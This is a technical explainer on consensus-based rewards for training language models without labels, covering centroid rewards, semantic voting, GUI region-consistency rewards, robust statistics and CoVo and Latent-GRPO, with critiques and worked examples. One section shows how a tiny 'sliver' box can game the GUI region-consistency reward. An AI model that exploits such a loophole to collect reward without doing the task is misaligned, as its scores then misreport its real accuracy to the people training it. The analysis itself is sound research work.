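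Decoding can only choose among outputs that the original model samples, but training can make rare outputs common, which may be why Llama's summaries scored so much higher after training than with decoding. Training can also make a weak model worse. When Ichihara and colleagues repeated the summarisation experiment with other models, most improved, but the two smallest Qwen2 models, with 0.5 and 1.5 billion parameters, clearly got worse. A small model may produce too few good summaries for it to benefit from imitating the average one.

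Similarity scores would not reveal some plausible errors. One trained model translated "3 minutes to go..." into Japanese as a statement that something finishes in three minutes. The sentence is fluent and worded much like a correct translation, so a metric that compares texts may hardly penalise it.

Whether the training is worthwhile also depends on how much the model will be used. On one A100 processor, training and evaluation on XSum took about 5 hours, and decoding took about 2 hours per 500 articles. Ichihara and colleagues put the break-even point at roughly 1,300 articles.

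### From pairwise similarity to a centroid

Comparing every pair is unnecessary when the similarity is a cosine between embeddings, which are vectors that represent the meaning of a text. Scale each rollout's embedding $e_i$ to length 1. The cosine similarity of two rollouts is then the dot product $e_i \cdot e_j$, and the average over the group is

$$\frac{1}{G} \sum_{j=1}^{G} e_i \cdot e_j = e_i \cdot \left( \frac{1}{G} \sum_{j=1}^{G} e_j \right) = e_i \cdot c$$

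where $c$ is the centroid, the mean of the embeddings. So one dot product with the centroid gives the same number as $G$ pairwise comparisons. The squared distance to the centroid is

$$\|e_i - c\|^2 = 1 + \|c\|^2 - 2\, e_i \cdot c$$

and $\|c\|^2$ is the same for every rollout in the group. The rollout with the highest average similarity is therefore the one closest to the centroid, and the whole ranking agrees. Under GRPO the match is even closer. Average cosine similarity and negative squared distance to the centroid differ only by a constant and a positive factor, so they give identical advantages. Plain distance, without squaring, preserves the ranking but spaces the rewards differently.

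The mean reward in the group is $c \cdot c = \|c\|^2$, which reaches 1 only when all the embeddings are identical. The frequency reward fits the same formula if each distinct answer has its own axis, perpendicular to the others.

Suppose four summaries have embeddings in a plane, at angles of 0°, 10°, 20° and 90°:

| Embedding | Average similarity | Advantage | Average similarity without the outlier |
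|---|---|---|---|
| 0° | 0.731 | +0.30 | 0.975 |
| 10° | 0.786 | +0.61 | 0.990 |
| 20° | 0.817 | +0.79 | 0.975 |
| 90° | 0.379 | −1.71 | – |

The outlier at 90° correctly gets a strongly negative advantage, but it also pulls the centroid towards itself. As a result, the summary at 20° scores higher than the one at 10°, which is in the middle of the three that agree. Removing the outlier, or giving it less weight in the centroid, gives the middle summary the highest score.

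The derivation requires the similarity to be a dot product of vectors. BLEURT encodes both texts together, so it gives no separate vectors to average into a centroid, and Consensus GRPO has to compare every pair. COMET embeds each text separately before combining the embeddings, which translation researchers have used to speed up decoding. *Linear-time Minimum Bayes Risk Decoding with Reference Aggregation* (2024) averages the embeddings of the samples and scores each candidate once against that average. *Centroid-Based Efficient Minimum Bayes Risk Decoding* (2024) groups the samples into a few clusters and compares candidates with the cluster centroids. Both methods are approximations, because the final COMET score is not a linear function of the embeddings.

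The centroid of a set of outputs is the average of their embeddings, and it usually doesn't match the embedding of any actual output. Decoding has to return a text, so it uses the medoid, the member of the set with the smallest total distance to the others. *Generating Diverse and High-Quality Texts by Minimum Bayes Risk Decoding* (2024) describes minimum Bayes risk decoding as the search for a medoid, with negative utility as the distance. A reward can use the centroid instead, because it only requires a point from which to measure each output's distance.

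The medoid is also the member nearest the centroid when distances are squared, or when vectors of length 1 are compared by cosine similarity. With ordinary distance, the two can differ. For example, the numbers 0, 1, 2, 3 and 14 have a mean of 4, so the nearest member is 3. The medoid is 2, because its distances to the others add up to 16, compared with 17 for 3. Moving the 14 further out would shift the mean but leave the medoid at 2. *Ultra Fast Medoid Identification via Correlated Sequential Halving* (2019) mentions this lower sensitivity to outliers as a reason for using medoids in clustering.

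### Semantic voting

Jiang, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Semantic Voting*, deal with outliers by removing them before scoring. For each input, their method works as follows:

1. Sample 64 outputs from the model.
2. Compute an embedding of each output with SimCSE, a small separate model.
3. Group the embeddings into clusters and keep only the largest.
4. Score each remaining output by its average cosine similarity to the others in the cluster.
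5. Pair the highest-scoring output with the lowest-scoring one, and train the model to prefer the first, using direct preference optimization.

Both outputs in the preference pair come from the largest cluster. The winner is the output closest to the cluster's centroid, as derived above. The model therefore learns to prefer a central answer to a less typical one, and never trains on outliers outside the cluster.

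Jiang and colleagues trained six Llama and Qwen2.5 models on unlabelled test inputs. They compared the method with two others, one that built preference pairs from the model's scores of its own outputs (self-judging) and one that built them from low entropy. The table gives average BLEU for translation into English from German, French, Russian and Spanish.

| Model | Before training | Self-judging | Low entropy | Semantic voting |
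|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 1B | 3.6 | 2.4 | 4.0 | 5.1 |
| Qwen 1.5B | 15.1 | 4.0 | 18.5 | 18.4 |
| Llama 3B | 7.1 | 4.0 | 12.0 | 9.1 |
| Qwen 3B | 18.2 | 18.6 | 19.5 | 20.0 |
| Qwen 7B | 17.9 | 19.3 | 13.4 | 20.0 |
| Llama 8B | 21.9 | 16.4 | 10.9 | 22.3 |

Semantic voting improved every model's average, while the other two methods sometimes made models much worse. Llama 8B scored zero on German after low-entropy training. But semantic voting improved Llama 8B, the best translator of the six, by only half a point, and low-entropy training did considerably better than semantic voting on Llama 3B. Results were also uneven on summaries. On CNN/DailyMail, Qwen 7B's ROUGE-L rose from 16.4 to 20.7, while Llama 8B's stayed at 20.7. Building the pairs took 0.1% to 5% of the time the other methods needed.

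Some of the gains could come from learning the output format, since the models had to put their answers in a box. Qwen 3B never produced a valid answer on the summarisation tasks, so it had nothing to train on. As a control, Jiang and colleagues swapped the winner and loser in every pair and trained again. The swapped pairs contain the same correctly formatted outputs, so if the models had only learned the format, the swapped training should have helped as well. In nearly all cases it left the model worse than before training.

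The clustering step mattered for Llama 1B, which produces many off-topic outputs, but not for Qwen 1.5B, which did as well or slightly better without it. The choice of embedding model also mattered more for Llama 1B. Qwen 1.5B averaged between 17.8 and 18.5 BLEU with each of four embedding models, while Llama 1B got 5.1 with SimCSE but 3.5 with DeBERTa-v3, slightly below its score before training. When a model's samples are scattered, the location of their centre can depend on the embedding model.

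Jiang and colleagues also used the similarity scores directly as GRPO rewards. Average results were competitive but varied noticeably between runs, much more than with EMPO, which bases rewards on cluster size. Small, noisy differences in similarity probably caused the variation, since rounding the scores to five levels reduced it considerably.

### Agreement between boxes on a screen

Software agents that operate a computer need to find things on the screen. Given a screenshot and an instruction such as "open the settings", the model outputs a point or a rectangular box. Du, Yan and colleagues (2025), in *Test-Time Reinforcement Learning for GUI Grounding via Region Consistency*, measure agreement by letting each predicted box cast one vote for every pixel inside it. Let $v_{x,y}$ be the number of boxes that cover pixel $(x, y)$, and $v_{\max}$ the highest count anywhere on the screen. The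 reward for box $r_k$, which covers $|r_k|$ pixels, is

$$R_k = \frac{1}{|r_k|\, v_{\max}} \sum_{(x,y) \in r_k} v_{x,y}$$

A box's agreement score is the average number of votes per pixel in the box, as a share of the maximum. For models that output points, the method first expands each point into a square 50 pixels wide.

The same votes can also improve answers without training. Du and colleagues do this by sampling 64 predictions and returning the largest region with the maximum vote count. They call this GUI-RC, and the training method GUI-RCPO. Training used GRPO with 16 samples per input, on the screenshots of the ScreenSpot-v2 benchmark without their labels. Accuracy on that benchmark was as follows:

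| Model | Before | Voting only | Training only |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-VL-3B | 80.1% | 82.6% | 85.1% |
| Qwen2.5-VL-7B | 86.5% | 88.5% | 88.9% |
| UI-TARS-1.5-7B | 90.2% | 91.1% | 91.0% |

The two Qwen models also improved on ScreenSpot-Pro, a harder benchmark of professional software that was not used in training. The 3B model went from 20.2% to 24.7% and the 7B model from 19.8% to 25.9%. UI-TARS, which already specialised in this task, gained less than a point on either benchmark. That gain means little, because *Right Click, Wrong Box* (2026), which tested a different reward, found effects of up to 1.42 points on ScreenSpot-v2 that reversed when training was repeated with another random seed. The 3B model's gain of 5 points is well outside that range.

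The formula has a weakness, however, because dividing by the box's area means that nothing rewards a box for covering the whole button. A box gets the maximum reward of 1 if every pixel in it has the maximum vote count, and a single pixel in the right place meets that condition. Suppose three boxes have the same top and bottom edges and run from 0 to 100, 10 to 110 and 20 to 120 pixels across. Then add a sliver two pixels wide, from 50 to 52:

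| Box | Reward without the sliver | Reward with the sliver | Advantage with the sliver |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 to 100 | 0.90 | 0.68 | −0.64 |
| 10 to 110 | 0.93 | 0.71 | −0.45 |
| 20 to 120 | 0.90 | 0.68 | −0.64 |
| 50 to 52 | – | 1.00 | +1.73 |

The sliver scores highest and lowers the other rewards, because its own vote raises the maximum count from three to four and only the pixels inside it reach four. All three sensible boxes get negative advantages. This holds for any small box inside the region of greatest agreement, since only boxes inside that small box can match its reward. A larger group doesn't help much. If 15 identical boxes surround one sliver, each scores about 0.94, but GRPO's scaling still gives the sliver +3.87 and the others −0.26.

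The accuracy figures cannot show whether the trained models exploited this, because the benchmark counts a box as correct if its centre lies inside the true box. A model could shrink its boxes towards the middle of the button without losing accuracy. Du and colleagues say that training encourages more concentrated regions, and they raised the sampling temperature from 0.5 to 1.0 when they applied voting to the trained models. "Concentrated" could mean smaller, closer together or both. Training lasted only about 40 steps and included a KL penalty, which would have limited any shrinking. Models that output points can't shrink their boxes, because every point expands to a square of the same size.

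The average utility from minimum Bayes risk decoding would remove the incentive for box models too. A suitable $u$ is the area that two boxes share divided by the total area they cover. For the sliver, $u$ is only 0.02 with each of the other three boxes, so its average over the group of four, including itself, is 0.27. The box from 0 to 100 averages 0.63.

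## How does robust aggregation handle outliers?

Rewarding rollouts for closeness to a centre works best when the centre lies among the rollouts that agree. The average often lies elsewhere because one outlier can pull it away from all the other rollouts. Robust statistics, the study of methods that tolerate bad data, offers several alternatives to the average, but they help only when the bad rollouts are a minority.

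### The mean and the median

Suppose five rollouts estimate a quantity and answer 10, 11, 12, 13 and 90. The mean is 27.2, which is not close to any of them. The median, the middle value in sorted order, is 12. If each rollout's reward is its negative distance to the centre, GRPO produces these advantages:

| Answer | Reward (mean) | Advantage | Reward (median) | Advantage |
|---|---|---|---|---|
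| 10 | −17.2 | +0.42 | −2 | +0.47 |
| 11 | −16.2 | +0.47 | −1 | +0.50 |
| 12 | −15.2 | +0.53 | 0 | +0.53 |
| 13 | −14.2 | +0.58 | −1 | +0.50 |
| 90 | −62.8 | −2.00 | −78 | −2.00 |

With the mean as the centre, 13 gets the highest reward, but only because it is on the same side as the outlier. Using the median instead gives 12 the highest reward.

The median corrects the order, but the four sensible answers still get almost equal advantages because the outlier inflates the standard deviation, by which GRPO divides. Rousseeuw and Hubert (2017), in *Anomaly Detection by Robust Statistics*, show the same effect with five measurements of a length, with 6.31 misrecorded as 63.1. The error raises the standard deviation from 0.035 to 25.41. The wrong value is only 1.79 standard deviations from the mean, so a common rule that flags anything beyond 2.5 misses it. No value in a sample of $n$ can be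 more than $(n-1)/\sqrt{n}$ standard deviations from the mean, so this rule cannot flag anything in a group of eight or fewer.

The median absolute deviation (MAD) is a robust alternative to the standard deviation. It is the median distance of the values from their median, multiplied by 1.4826 so that it matches the standard deviation for normally distributed data. In one example with an erroneous value, the MAD is 0.044 whether or not that value is included, and the value lies more than 1,277 MADs from the median.

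Another remedy is a reward that levels off with distance. If $d$ is the distance to the median and the reward is $1/(1+d)$, the answer 12 gets an advantage of +1.66, 11 and 13 get +0.10, 10 gets −0.43 and 90 gets −1.43. This separates the sensible answers well, which a robust centre alone would not have done.

### Breakdown points

The breakdown point measures how much bad data an estimator can tolerate. Rousseeuw and Hubert define it as the smallest share of the data that one must replace to move the estimate arbitrarily far. For the mean of $n$ values, it is $1/n$, because replacing one value with a huge one is enough, and it approaches zero as the sample grows.

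A trimmed mean discards a fixed share of the values at each end and averages the rest. For the five answers above, dropping the lowest and the highest leaves 11, 12 and 13, with a mean of 12. If a second answer is also wrong and the group is 10, 11, 12, 90 and 91, the trimmed mean rises to 37.7 while the median stays at 12.

Embeddings have no sorted order, so the ordinary median has to be replaced with another kind, such as the geometric median, which is the point with the smallest total distance to all the data points. For numbers on a line, it is the ordinary median. Unlike the medoid, it doesn't have to be one of the data points.

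| Centre | Bad values needed to break it, out of 5 | Breakdown point in large samples |
|---|---|---|
| Mean | 1 | 0% |
| Trimmed mean, 20% off each end | 2 | 20% |
| Median | 3 | 50% |
| Geometric median | 3 | 50% |

(Some authors count the largest share that does no unbounded damage, as do the MIT course notes *Robustness, breakdown points, and 1-dimensional location M-estimators* (2003). The median of five then has a breakdown point of 2/5 instead of 3/5. For the geometric median, *A data-based notion of quantiles on Hadamard spaces* (2025) corrects an exact formula from Lopuhaa and Rousseeuw (1991), in *Breakdown Points of Affine Equivariant Estimators of Multivariate Location and Covariance Matrices*. The older proof overlooked samples that have more than one geometric median, which matters when the number of points is even.)

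The geometric median also corrects the result in the earlier example, where four summaries have embeddings at 0°, 10°, 20° and 90°. The centroid's direction is 27°, beyond all three summaries that agree, so the one at 20° scored highest. The geometric median's direction is 11°, and the nearest summary is the one at 10°, in the middle of the three.

Taking the median of each coordinate separately is simpler. *On the breakdown point of transport-based quantiles* (2024) lists this coordinatewise median and the geometric median as efficient to compute, both with a breakdown point of 1/2. However, the coordinatewise median depends on the choice of axes and can fall outside the convex hull of the vectors. For the three vectors (1, 0, 0), (0, 1, 0) and (0, 0, 1), it is the origin, which is outside the triangle they form.

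No reasonable estimator of a centre can withstand corruption of half the values. If a sample has five values near 0 and five near 1,000, either group could be the corrupted half. An estimator that withstood 50% corruption would therefore have to return an estimate near both 0 and 1,000, which is impossible. The proof in the MIT notes uses this argument and assumes only that adding a constant to every value adds the same constant to the estimate.

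If embeddings are scaled to length 1, no estimate based on them can move arbitrarily far, so even the mean never breaks down in the formal sense. In a group of $G$ rollouts, replacing one embedding moves the centroid by at most $2/G$, or 0.25 for a group of eight. Scaling therefore removes the worst risk, that one very long vector determines the centre, but it doesn't make the centroid robust enough to rank rollouts well. The four summaries all had embeddings of length 1, and the outlier still changed which one scored highest.

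### Iterative reweighting

The median uses only the order of the values, so it discards information when the data are clean. Rousseeuw and Hubert note that it is less efficient than the mean for normally distributed data. M-estimators are a compromise. They average the data but give distant points less weight, and a program can compute them as follows:

1. Start from a rough estimate of the centre.
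2. Give each point $x_i$ a weight $w_i$ that depends on its distance $d_i$ from the current estimate.
3. Replace the estimate with the weighted average $\sum_i w_i x_i / \sum_i w_i$.
4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 until the estimate stops moving.

*Concentration study of M-estimators using the influence function* (2021) gives this procedure for vectors, starting from the coordinatewise median. *Silence the Judge* applies this kind of procedure to hidden states.

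A point's pull on the estimate is its weight times its distance. The main estimators differ in what happens to the pull as the distance grows:

| Estimator | Weight at distance $d$ | Pull of a very distant point |
|---|---|---|
| Mean | 1 | Grows without limit |
| Geometric median | $1/d$ | Always 1 |
| Huber | 1 up to $k$, then $k/d$ | At most $k$ |
| Tukey's bisquare | $(1 - (d/c)^2)^2$ up to $c$, then 0 | 0 |

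Huber's weights shrink with an answer's distance from the estimate but never reach zero. With $k = 2$ and the mean of the five answers, 27.2, as the starting estimate, the first round gives 90 a weight of 0.03 and the others weights between 0.12 and 0.14, so the estimate drops to 16.2. The next two rounds give 12.9 and 12.2, and the estimate settles at 12. Starting from 90 leads to the same result, but more slowly. Huber (1984) proved in *Finite Sample Breakdown of M- and P-Estimators* that the breakdown point is 1/2 whenever an answer's pull on the estimate is bounded and never decreases with distance.

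With the bisquare, distant points have no effect, which is useful when they are plainly wrong. But the result depends on the starting point. With $c = 10$, starting from the median gives 11.5, the mean of the four sensible answers. Starting at 90, the estimate never moves, because the other four answers are more than 10 away and get zero weight. Starting from the mean, 27.2, fails because every answer is more than 10 away and gets zero weight.

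Weights that only come close to zero can cause the same trouble. In *Redescending M-estimators and Deterministic Annealing*, Frühwirth and Waltenberger (2010) generated 364 points around one centre and 136 around another, six standard deviations away. When the weights fell off sharply, the function that the estimator minimises had two local minima, one for each cluster. They therefore begin with nearly equal weights, which puts the estimate near the mean, and make the weights fall off more sharply in stages, so that the starting point no longer matters. The method reliably finds the deeper minimum if the early estimate is closer to it than to the other.

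The cutoffs $k$ and $c$ also have to suit the spread of the data. *Multivariate Constrained Robust M-Regression for Shaping Forward Curves in Electricity Markets* (2018) therefore recommends a robust measure of spread as well as a robust starting estimate. The standard deviation of the five answers is 35.1. If $k$ is twice that, 90 counts as close to the mean, so every answer keeps full weight and Huber's method returns the mean, 27.2. Using the MAD, 1.48, avoids this problem. But when more than half the rollouts give exactly the same answer, as often happens in a group, the MAD is zero and the program would have to divide by it. The MIT notes handle this case by returning the median.

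Long iteration may be unnecessary. Lopuhaa and Rousseeuw proved that a single round of reweighting from a robust start preserves the breakdown point.

### When the correct answers are the minority

All these guarantees assume that most of the data are good. Suppose the five rollouts answer 10, 12, 90, 91 and 92, and the correct answer is 12. The median is 90. Rewards based on distance to the median give 90 an advantage of +0.84 and 12 an advantage of −1.20, so training makes the correct answer less likely.

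Here, the more robust the estimator, the further its centre is from the correct answer, 12. The mean is 59, the trimmed mean is 64.3 and the median is 90. The bisquare has one solution at 91 and another at 11. A program that started from 12 would find the solution at 11, but the five numbers give no reason to prefer it, and the usual start from the median leads to 91. Keeping only the largest cluster of outputs, as in semantic voting, has the same limitation.

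Robust estimators find where most of the data lie, and an outlier is a point far from there. Rousseeuw and Hubert stress that outliers need not be errors. In one of their data sets, which has 47 stars, four giant stars fall far from the pattern of the rest. The giants were measured accurately but belong to a different population. Rousseeuw and Hubert advise investigating such points before deciding what to do with them. A consensus reward penalises every outlier without any such investigation. According to *When Does Exploration Prevent Collapse?* (2026), repeated training on rewards for self-consistency collapses the policy onto its initial majority.

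### CoVo

One way to rely less on the majority is to look at how each rollout reached its answer. Zhang, Yao and colleagues (2025), in *Consistent Paths Lead to Truth*, do this with a method called CoVo, short for consistency and volatility. They sample 16 rollouts per prompt and split each one into steps, for example at line breaks. After each step they measure how probable the model finds each final answer that appeared anywhere in the group. The distance from a partial rollout $s$ to an answer $y$ is the negative log-probability of the answer, divided by its length $|y|$ in tokens:

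$$\text{distance}(s, y) = \frac{-\log \pi_\theta(y \mid s)}{|y|}$$

A rollout's consistency is the share of its intermediate points at which its own final answer is the closest. Its volatility is the position of the last point at which another answer was closer, divided by the number of points. If a rollout has ten points, numbered 0 to 9, and another answer is closer at points 0, 1 and 4, its consistency is 0.7 and its volatility is 0.4.

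On MMLU, a multiple-choice test of general knowledge, average consistency was 0.82 for correct rollouts and 0.24 for incorrect ones. Average volatility was 0.31 for correct rollouts and 0.82 for incorrect ones. These averages pool many questions, so part of each gap may come from differences in question difficulty. The reward has to separate right answers from wrong ones on the same question, which is harder.

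CoVo then groups the rollouts by final answer and gives all rollouts with the same answer the same reward. The simple version averages consistency minus volatility over the $n$ rollouts that share the answer:

$$r^L = \frac{1}{n} \sum_{i=1}^{n} (C_i - V_i)$$

Zhang, Yao and colleagues worry that a few abnormal rollouts could distort this average. They therefore turn each rollout into an arrow in the plane, with length $C_i$ and an angle of $V_i$ radians, and use the length of the average arrow:

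$$r^V = \frac{1}{n} \left\| \sum_{i=1}^{n} C_i \, (\cos V_i, \sin V_i) \right\|$$

Arrows that point in different directions partly cancel, so disagreement about volatility lowers the reward.

Because both versions average within an answer, the number of votes doesn't matter. If three rollouts share an answer with an average consistency of 0.3 and two share another with 0.8, the second answer can earn more. CoVo can therefore reward a correct minority answer, which no median of the answers can do. If the model has a firm misconception, CoVo would still reward the wrong answer, because the model would assign it a high probability at every step.

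The total reward also includes a curiosity bonus for steps to which the model assigns low probability, with a penalty that stops a few very improbable tokens from dominating. Measuring the distances adds about 4.5 seconds of computation per rollout for a 7B model on an A100 processor.

#### How far the proof goes

Zhang, Yao and colleagues offer a proof that the arrow version is more robust. They consider one rollout whose consistency rises by $\Delta c$ while everything else stays fixed. The linear reward then rises by $\Delta c / n$, and the arrow reward rises by at most $\Delta c / n$.

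This result is weak because it allows the two rewards to be equally sensitive, as they are when the volatilities are equal. Suppose four rollouts share a wrong answer, all with volatility 0.8 and consistency 0.2, and the consistency of one then rises to 0.9. Both rewards rise by 0.175, while the median consistency stays at 0.2. The proof also covers only abnormally high consistency, although the stated worry was abnormally low consistency or high volatility. The triangle inequality extends the bound to those cases, but the bound still shows only that the arrow reward is no more sensitive than the linear one, which would also be true of the linear reward divided by two.

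The arrow version also nearly removes volatility from the reward. All the angles lie between 0 and 1 radian (57°), so the arrows never cancel much. The reward is always between 88% and 100% of the average consistency. Two rollouts with the same answer and a consistency of 0.8 would get these rewards:

| Volatilities | Linear reward | Arrow reward |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 and 0.1 | 0.70 | 0.80 |
| 0.1 and 0.9 | 0.30 | 0.74 |
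| 0.9 and 0.9 | −0.10 | 0.80 |

The arrow reward is as high when both rollouts are highly volatile as when neither is. The paper also argues that the arrow reward falls as volatility rises, on the assumption that the change moves a rollout away from the rest of its group. From the second row to the third, however, the rollout moves towards the group, and the reward rises.

#### Results

Zhang, Yao and colleagues trained three instruction-tuned models on mathematics prompts without answers. The table gives average accuracy over seven tests, four in mathematics and three covering science, general knowledge and common sense. The run with gold answers used Reinforce++, the same training algorithm as CoVo.

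| Model | Before training | Gold answers | EMPO | TTRL | CoVo |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama3.2-3B | 41.8 | 45.2 | 45.3 | 45.3 | 45.6 |
| Qwen2.5-3B | 51.8 | 54.4 | 54.0 | 54.4 | 55.0 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 62.1 | 64.0 | 63.4 | 63.5 | 64.0 |

CoVo matched or slightly beat gold answers, but so did plain majority voting on the two smaller models. Its lead over TTRL is 0.3 to 0.6 points, and for the Qwen models much of that comes from one more AMC problem. CoVo's advantage in variety is clearer. On MATH, Self-BLEU, which measures how much a model's outputs overlap in wording, rose from 0.69 before training to 0.93 after TTRL, but only to 0.79 after CoVo.

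The ablation trained two of the models with parts of the reward removed:

| Reward | Llama3.2-3B | Qwen2.5-3B |
|---|---|---|
| Curiosity only | 36.1 | 47.1 |
| Linear | 44.2 | 53.0 |
| Arrow | 45.2 | 53.9 |
| Linear and curiosity | 45.4 | 54.1 |
| Arrow and curiosity | 45.6 | 55.0 |

Training with curiosity alone made both models worse. The arrow version averaged 0.2 to 1.1 points higher than the linear version in all four comparisons, but the linear version did better each time on MMLU-Pro, a harder version of MMLU. With curiosity included, most of the gap on the Qwen model comes from two AMC problems.

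Zhang, Yao and colleagues see these results as evidence that the arrow version is more robust. But the linear version subtracts volatility in full and the arrow version hardly uses it, so the gain may come from dropping a noisy feature. Rewarding average consistency alone, or varying the share of abnormal rollouts, would help distinguish these explanations.

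## How does a reward from the centroid of hidden states work?

Latent-GRPO, the method in *Silence the Judge*, rewards a rollout when its last hidden state, the model's internal vector at the final token, is close to those of the rest of its group. Zhang, Ma and colleagues designed it to replace a judge model. Unlike a vote, it needs no extracted answers, and unlike semantic voting, it needs no separate embedding model. (An unrelated method with the same name, in *Latent-GRPO* (2026), trains models that reason in compressed internal vectors instead of text.)

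### Evidence that correct rollouts cluster

Latent-GRPO relies on the observation that the final hidden states of correct rollouts lie close together, while those of incorrect rollouts are scattered. Each hidden state is a vector with a thousand or more components.

The main evidence comes from a single prompt with 913 correct rollouts and 34 incorrect ones. On average, the correct rollouts were 0.249 from the centre and the incorrect ones 1.029. For vectors of length 1, these distances correspond to angles of about 14° and 62°. Zhang, Ma and colleagues show similar plots for other prompts in mathematics and science, each with 1,000 rollouts that GPT-4o graded for correctness.

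The prompt with 913 correct rollouts is a weak test because 96% of its rollouts were correct, so the centre will be near them anyway. The plot therefore can't show whether correct rollouts cluster because they are correct or because they are the most common kind. Prompts that the model usually gets wrong would be more informative.

Zhang, Ma and colleagues also looked at groups of eight rollouts, the size they use in training. In one group, the ranking by distance correlated at 0.927 with the ranking by GPT-4o's scores, where 1 would mean identical rankings. Across all groups, the best rollout by distance matched the external model's choice more than 85% of the time. That figure is hard to interpret without a baseline, since a rollout picked at random would often be right too if the model solves most of the problems.

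*Your Reasoning Model is Secretly a Reward Model* (Liang, Li and colleagues, 2026) provides better evidence that hidden states carry information about correctness. Its method subtracts the hidden states at the start of a model's reasoning from those at the end, then compares the result with two centroids, the average for solutions known to be correct and the average for solutions known to be wrong. With a model of 1.5 billion parameters, a vote among 64 answers solved 17 of the 30 problems in AIME 2024 (56.7%), while a vote among the 16 solutions that the method ranked highest solved 21 (70.0%).

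So hidden states can reveal something about correctness that a vote misses. However, an earlier version of that work, *CLUE* (2025), uses labelled solutions to build both centroids. Latent-GRPO has no labels and only one centroid, so its reward relies on the assumption that the rollouts near the centre are the good ones.

*Operational Proto-Introspection in Looped Language Models* (2026) reports a similar result with probes, which are small classifiers trained on hidden states. Once the baselines accounted for question difficulty, hidden states added little to predictions across questions, but they still distinguished correct from incorrect answers to the same question. GRPO needs this second ability because it compares rollouts for the same prompt. These probes also learned from labels.

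Wrong answers can form clusters too. *Geometry of Confabulation and Refusal in Small Language Models* (2026) reports that in the late layers of its model, refusals to answer formed one cluster and confident wrong answers formed another, tight cluster. The experiment pooled answers to different questions, so it doesn't directly test a GRPO group, but it is evidence against a general rule that errors scatter.

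### Iterative Robust Centroid Estimation

Latent-GRPO finds the centre of each group with a procedure called Iterative Robust Centroid Estimation, or IRCE:

1. Scale each final hidden state $h_i$ to length 1, giving $\tilde{h}_i = h_i / \|h_i\|$, so that only its direction counts.
2. Average these vectors and scale the result to length 1. This is the first estimate of the centroid, $\mu$.
3. Compute each rollout's distance from the estimate, $d_i = \|\tilde{h}_i - \mu\|$, and the standard deviation $\sigma$ of these distances.
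4. Give each rollout a weight proportional to $\exp(-d_i^2 / 2\sigma^2)$, so that the weights sum to 1.
5. Replace $\mu$ with the weighted average of the vectors, scaled to length 1.
6. Repeat steps 3 to 5, up to five times in all.
7. Set each reward to the negative distance from the final centroid, $R_i = -\|\tilde{h}_i - \mu\|$, then rescale the group's rewards so that the lowest is 0 and the highest is 1.

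This is a reweighting procedure like those for M-estimators, with weights that fall towards zero but never reach it. (The published settings also list a temperature of 0.5, but the equations don't include one.)

Suppose five rollouts have vectors in a plane, at angles of −5°, 0°, 5°, 10° and 90°. Their plain mean points to 16.4°, outside the range of the four that agree. The vectors' distances from this mean have a standard deviation of 0.392, which gives the vector at 90° a weight of only 0.003. The centroid points to 3.5° after one update and settles at about 2.9° after five. This is close to 2.5°, the middle of the four that agree, so the outlier now has little effect.

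| Vector | Distance from the mean | Weight in the first update | Advantage (plain mean) | Advantage (IRCE) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| −5° | 0.372 | 0.196 | +0.16 | +0.40 |
| 0° | 0.286 | 0.236 | +0.38 | +0.57 |
| 5° | 0.199 | 0.270 | +0.60 | +0.60 |
| 10° | 0.112 | 0.295 | +0.82 | +0.43 |
| 90° | 1.197 | 0.003 | −1.95 | −1.99 |

With the plain mean, the vector at 10° gets the highest reward because it is nearest to the outlier. With IRCE, the two vectors in the middle, at 0° and 5°, get the highest rewards.

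IRCE uses the standard deviation to decide which vectors count as distant, and outliers inflate it. The procedure still works well when a clear majority of the vectors agree. For example, with five vectors at 0° and three at 90°, the plain mean points to 31°, while IRCE settles at 3.4°.

The procedure favors the majority just as strongly when the majority is wrong. Suppose two correct rollouts have vectors at 0° and 5°, and three rollouts that share a mistake have vectors at 85°, 90° and 95°. The mean of all five points to 57.0°. One update moves the centroid to 86.4°, and it settles at 86.2°, within the range of the wrong rollouts. The correct rollouts get advantages of −1.27 and −1.17, and the wrong ones get between +0.70 and +0.91.

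Correct rollouts can be closest to the centroid without being a majority. If three of eight rollouts are correct and their hidden states point the same way, while the other five point at right angles to one another and to those three, the centroid is closest in direction to the correct three. A vote would also pick them, since three matching answers beat five different ones. When correct rollouts are a minority, both methods favor them only if the errors are scattered.

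### Nearly unanimous groups

The last step of IRCE, rescaling the rewards to between 0 and 1, changes nothing under GRPO. Rescaling multiplies each reward by a positive number $a$ and adds a constant $b$, so the new advantage is

$$A_i' = \frac{(aR_i + b) - (a \cdot \text{mean}(R) + b)}{a \cdot \text{std}(R)} = \frac{R_i - \text{mean}(R)}{\text{std}(R)} = A_i$$

By the same algebra, a group's overall spread does not affect the size of its advantages. Suppose eight rollouts all reach the same correct answer, and their distances from the centroid run from 0.010 to 0.017 in equal steps. The closest rollout gets an advantage of +1.53 and the furthest gets −1.53. A group with distances from 0.1 to 0.8 in equal steps gets the same eight advantages, although its distances cover a range a hundred times as wide.

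With a majority vote, this unanimous group would have no effect on training. *Verifiable Process Rewards for Agentic Reasoning*, a 2026 paper on training agents with step-by-step checks, masks out any group whose rewards are all identical. Under Latent-GRPO, the rewards in a group are almost never identical, so a correct rollout can get a large negative advantage for being slightly unusual.

This does harm if the small distances reflect wording or layout, because the model then learns to write in its own most typical style. But if they reflect the soundness of the reasoning, the model learns from groups that would teach it nothing under a vote. One could find out which by ranking rollouts with the same correct answer by distance from the centroid and checking whether the closer ones have better reasoning.

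GRPO programs usually add a tiny constant to the standard deviation to avoid dividing by zero. This constant would also shrink the advantages if the distances were almost identical, but rescaling the distances to between 0 and 1 first prevents that. Rescaling would also undo much of the benefit of switching to Dr. GRPO, which doesn't divide by the standard deviation, because every group's rewards would already run from 0 to 1.

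A remedy has to act after the advantages are computed. Mehrish and Vascon (2026) make the same point about GRPO's normalisation in *CoRE*, so they apply their measure of a group's coherence to the loss, the quantity that training minimises, instead of the reward. Their measure gives more weight to coherent groups, so it wouldn't reduce the effect of trivial differences. A weight that fell as the distances became nearly equal would reduce that effect.

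### Accuracy and training time

Zhang, Ma and colleagues trained instruction-tuned Qwen3 models with 0.6, 1.7 and 4 billion parameters. They used 2,000 problems from GSM8K, 3,000 from MATH and 4,500 from Open-Platypus, a mixed collection of reasoning questions. They sampled eight rollouts per prompt and set the KL penalty coefficient to 0.1, higher than in *DeepSeekMath*. They compared the centroid reward with yes-or-no judgments from GPT-4o. On GSM8K and MATH, they also compared it with a rule that checked answers against the key. They repeated the GPT-4o comparison on Llama3.2-3B.

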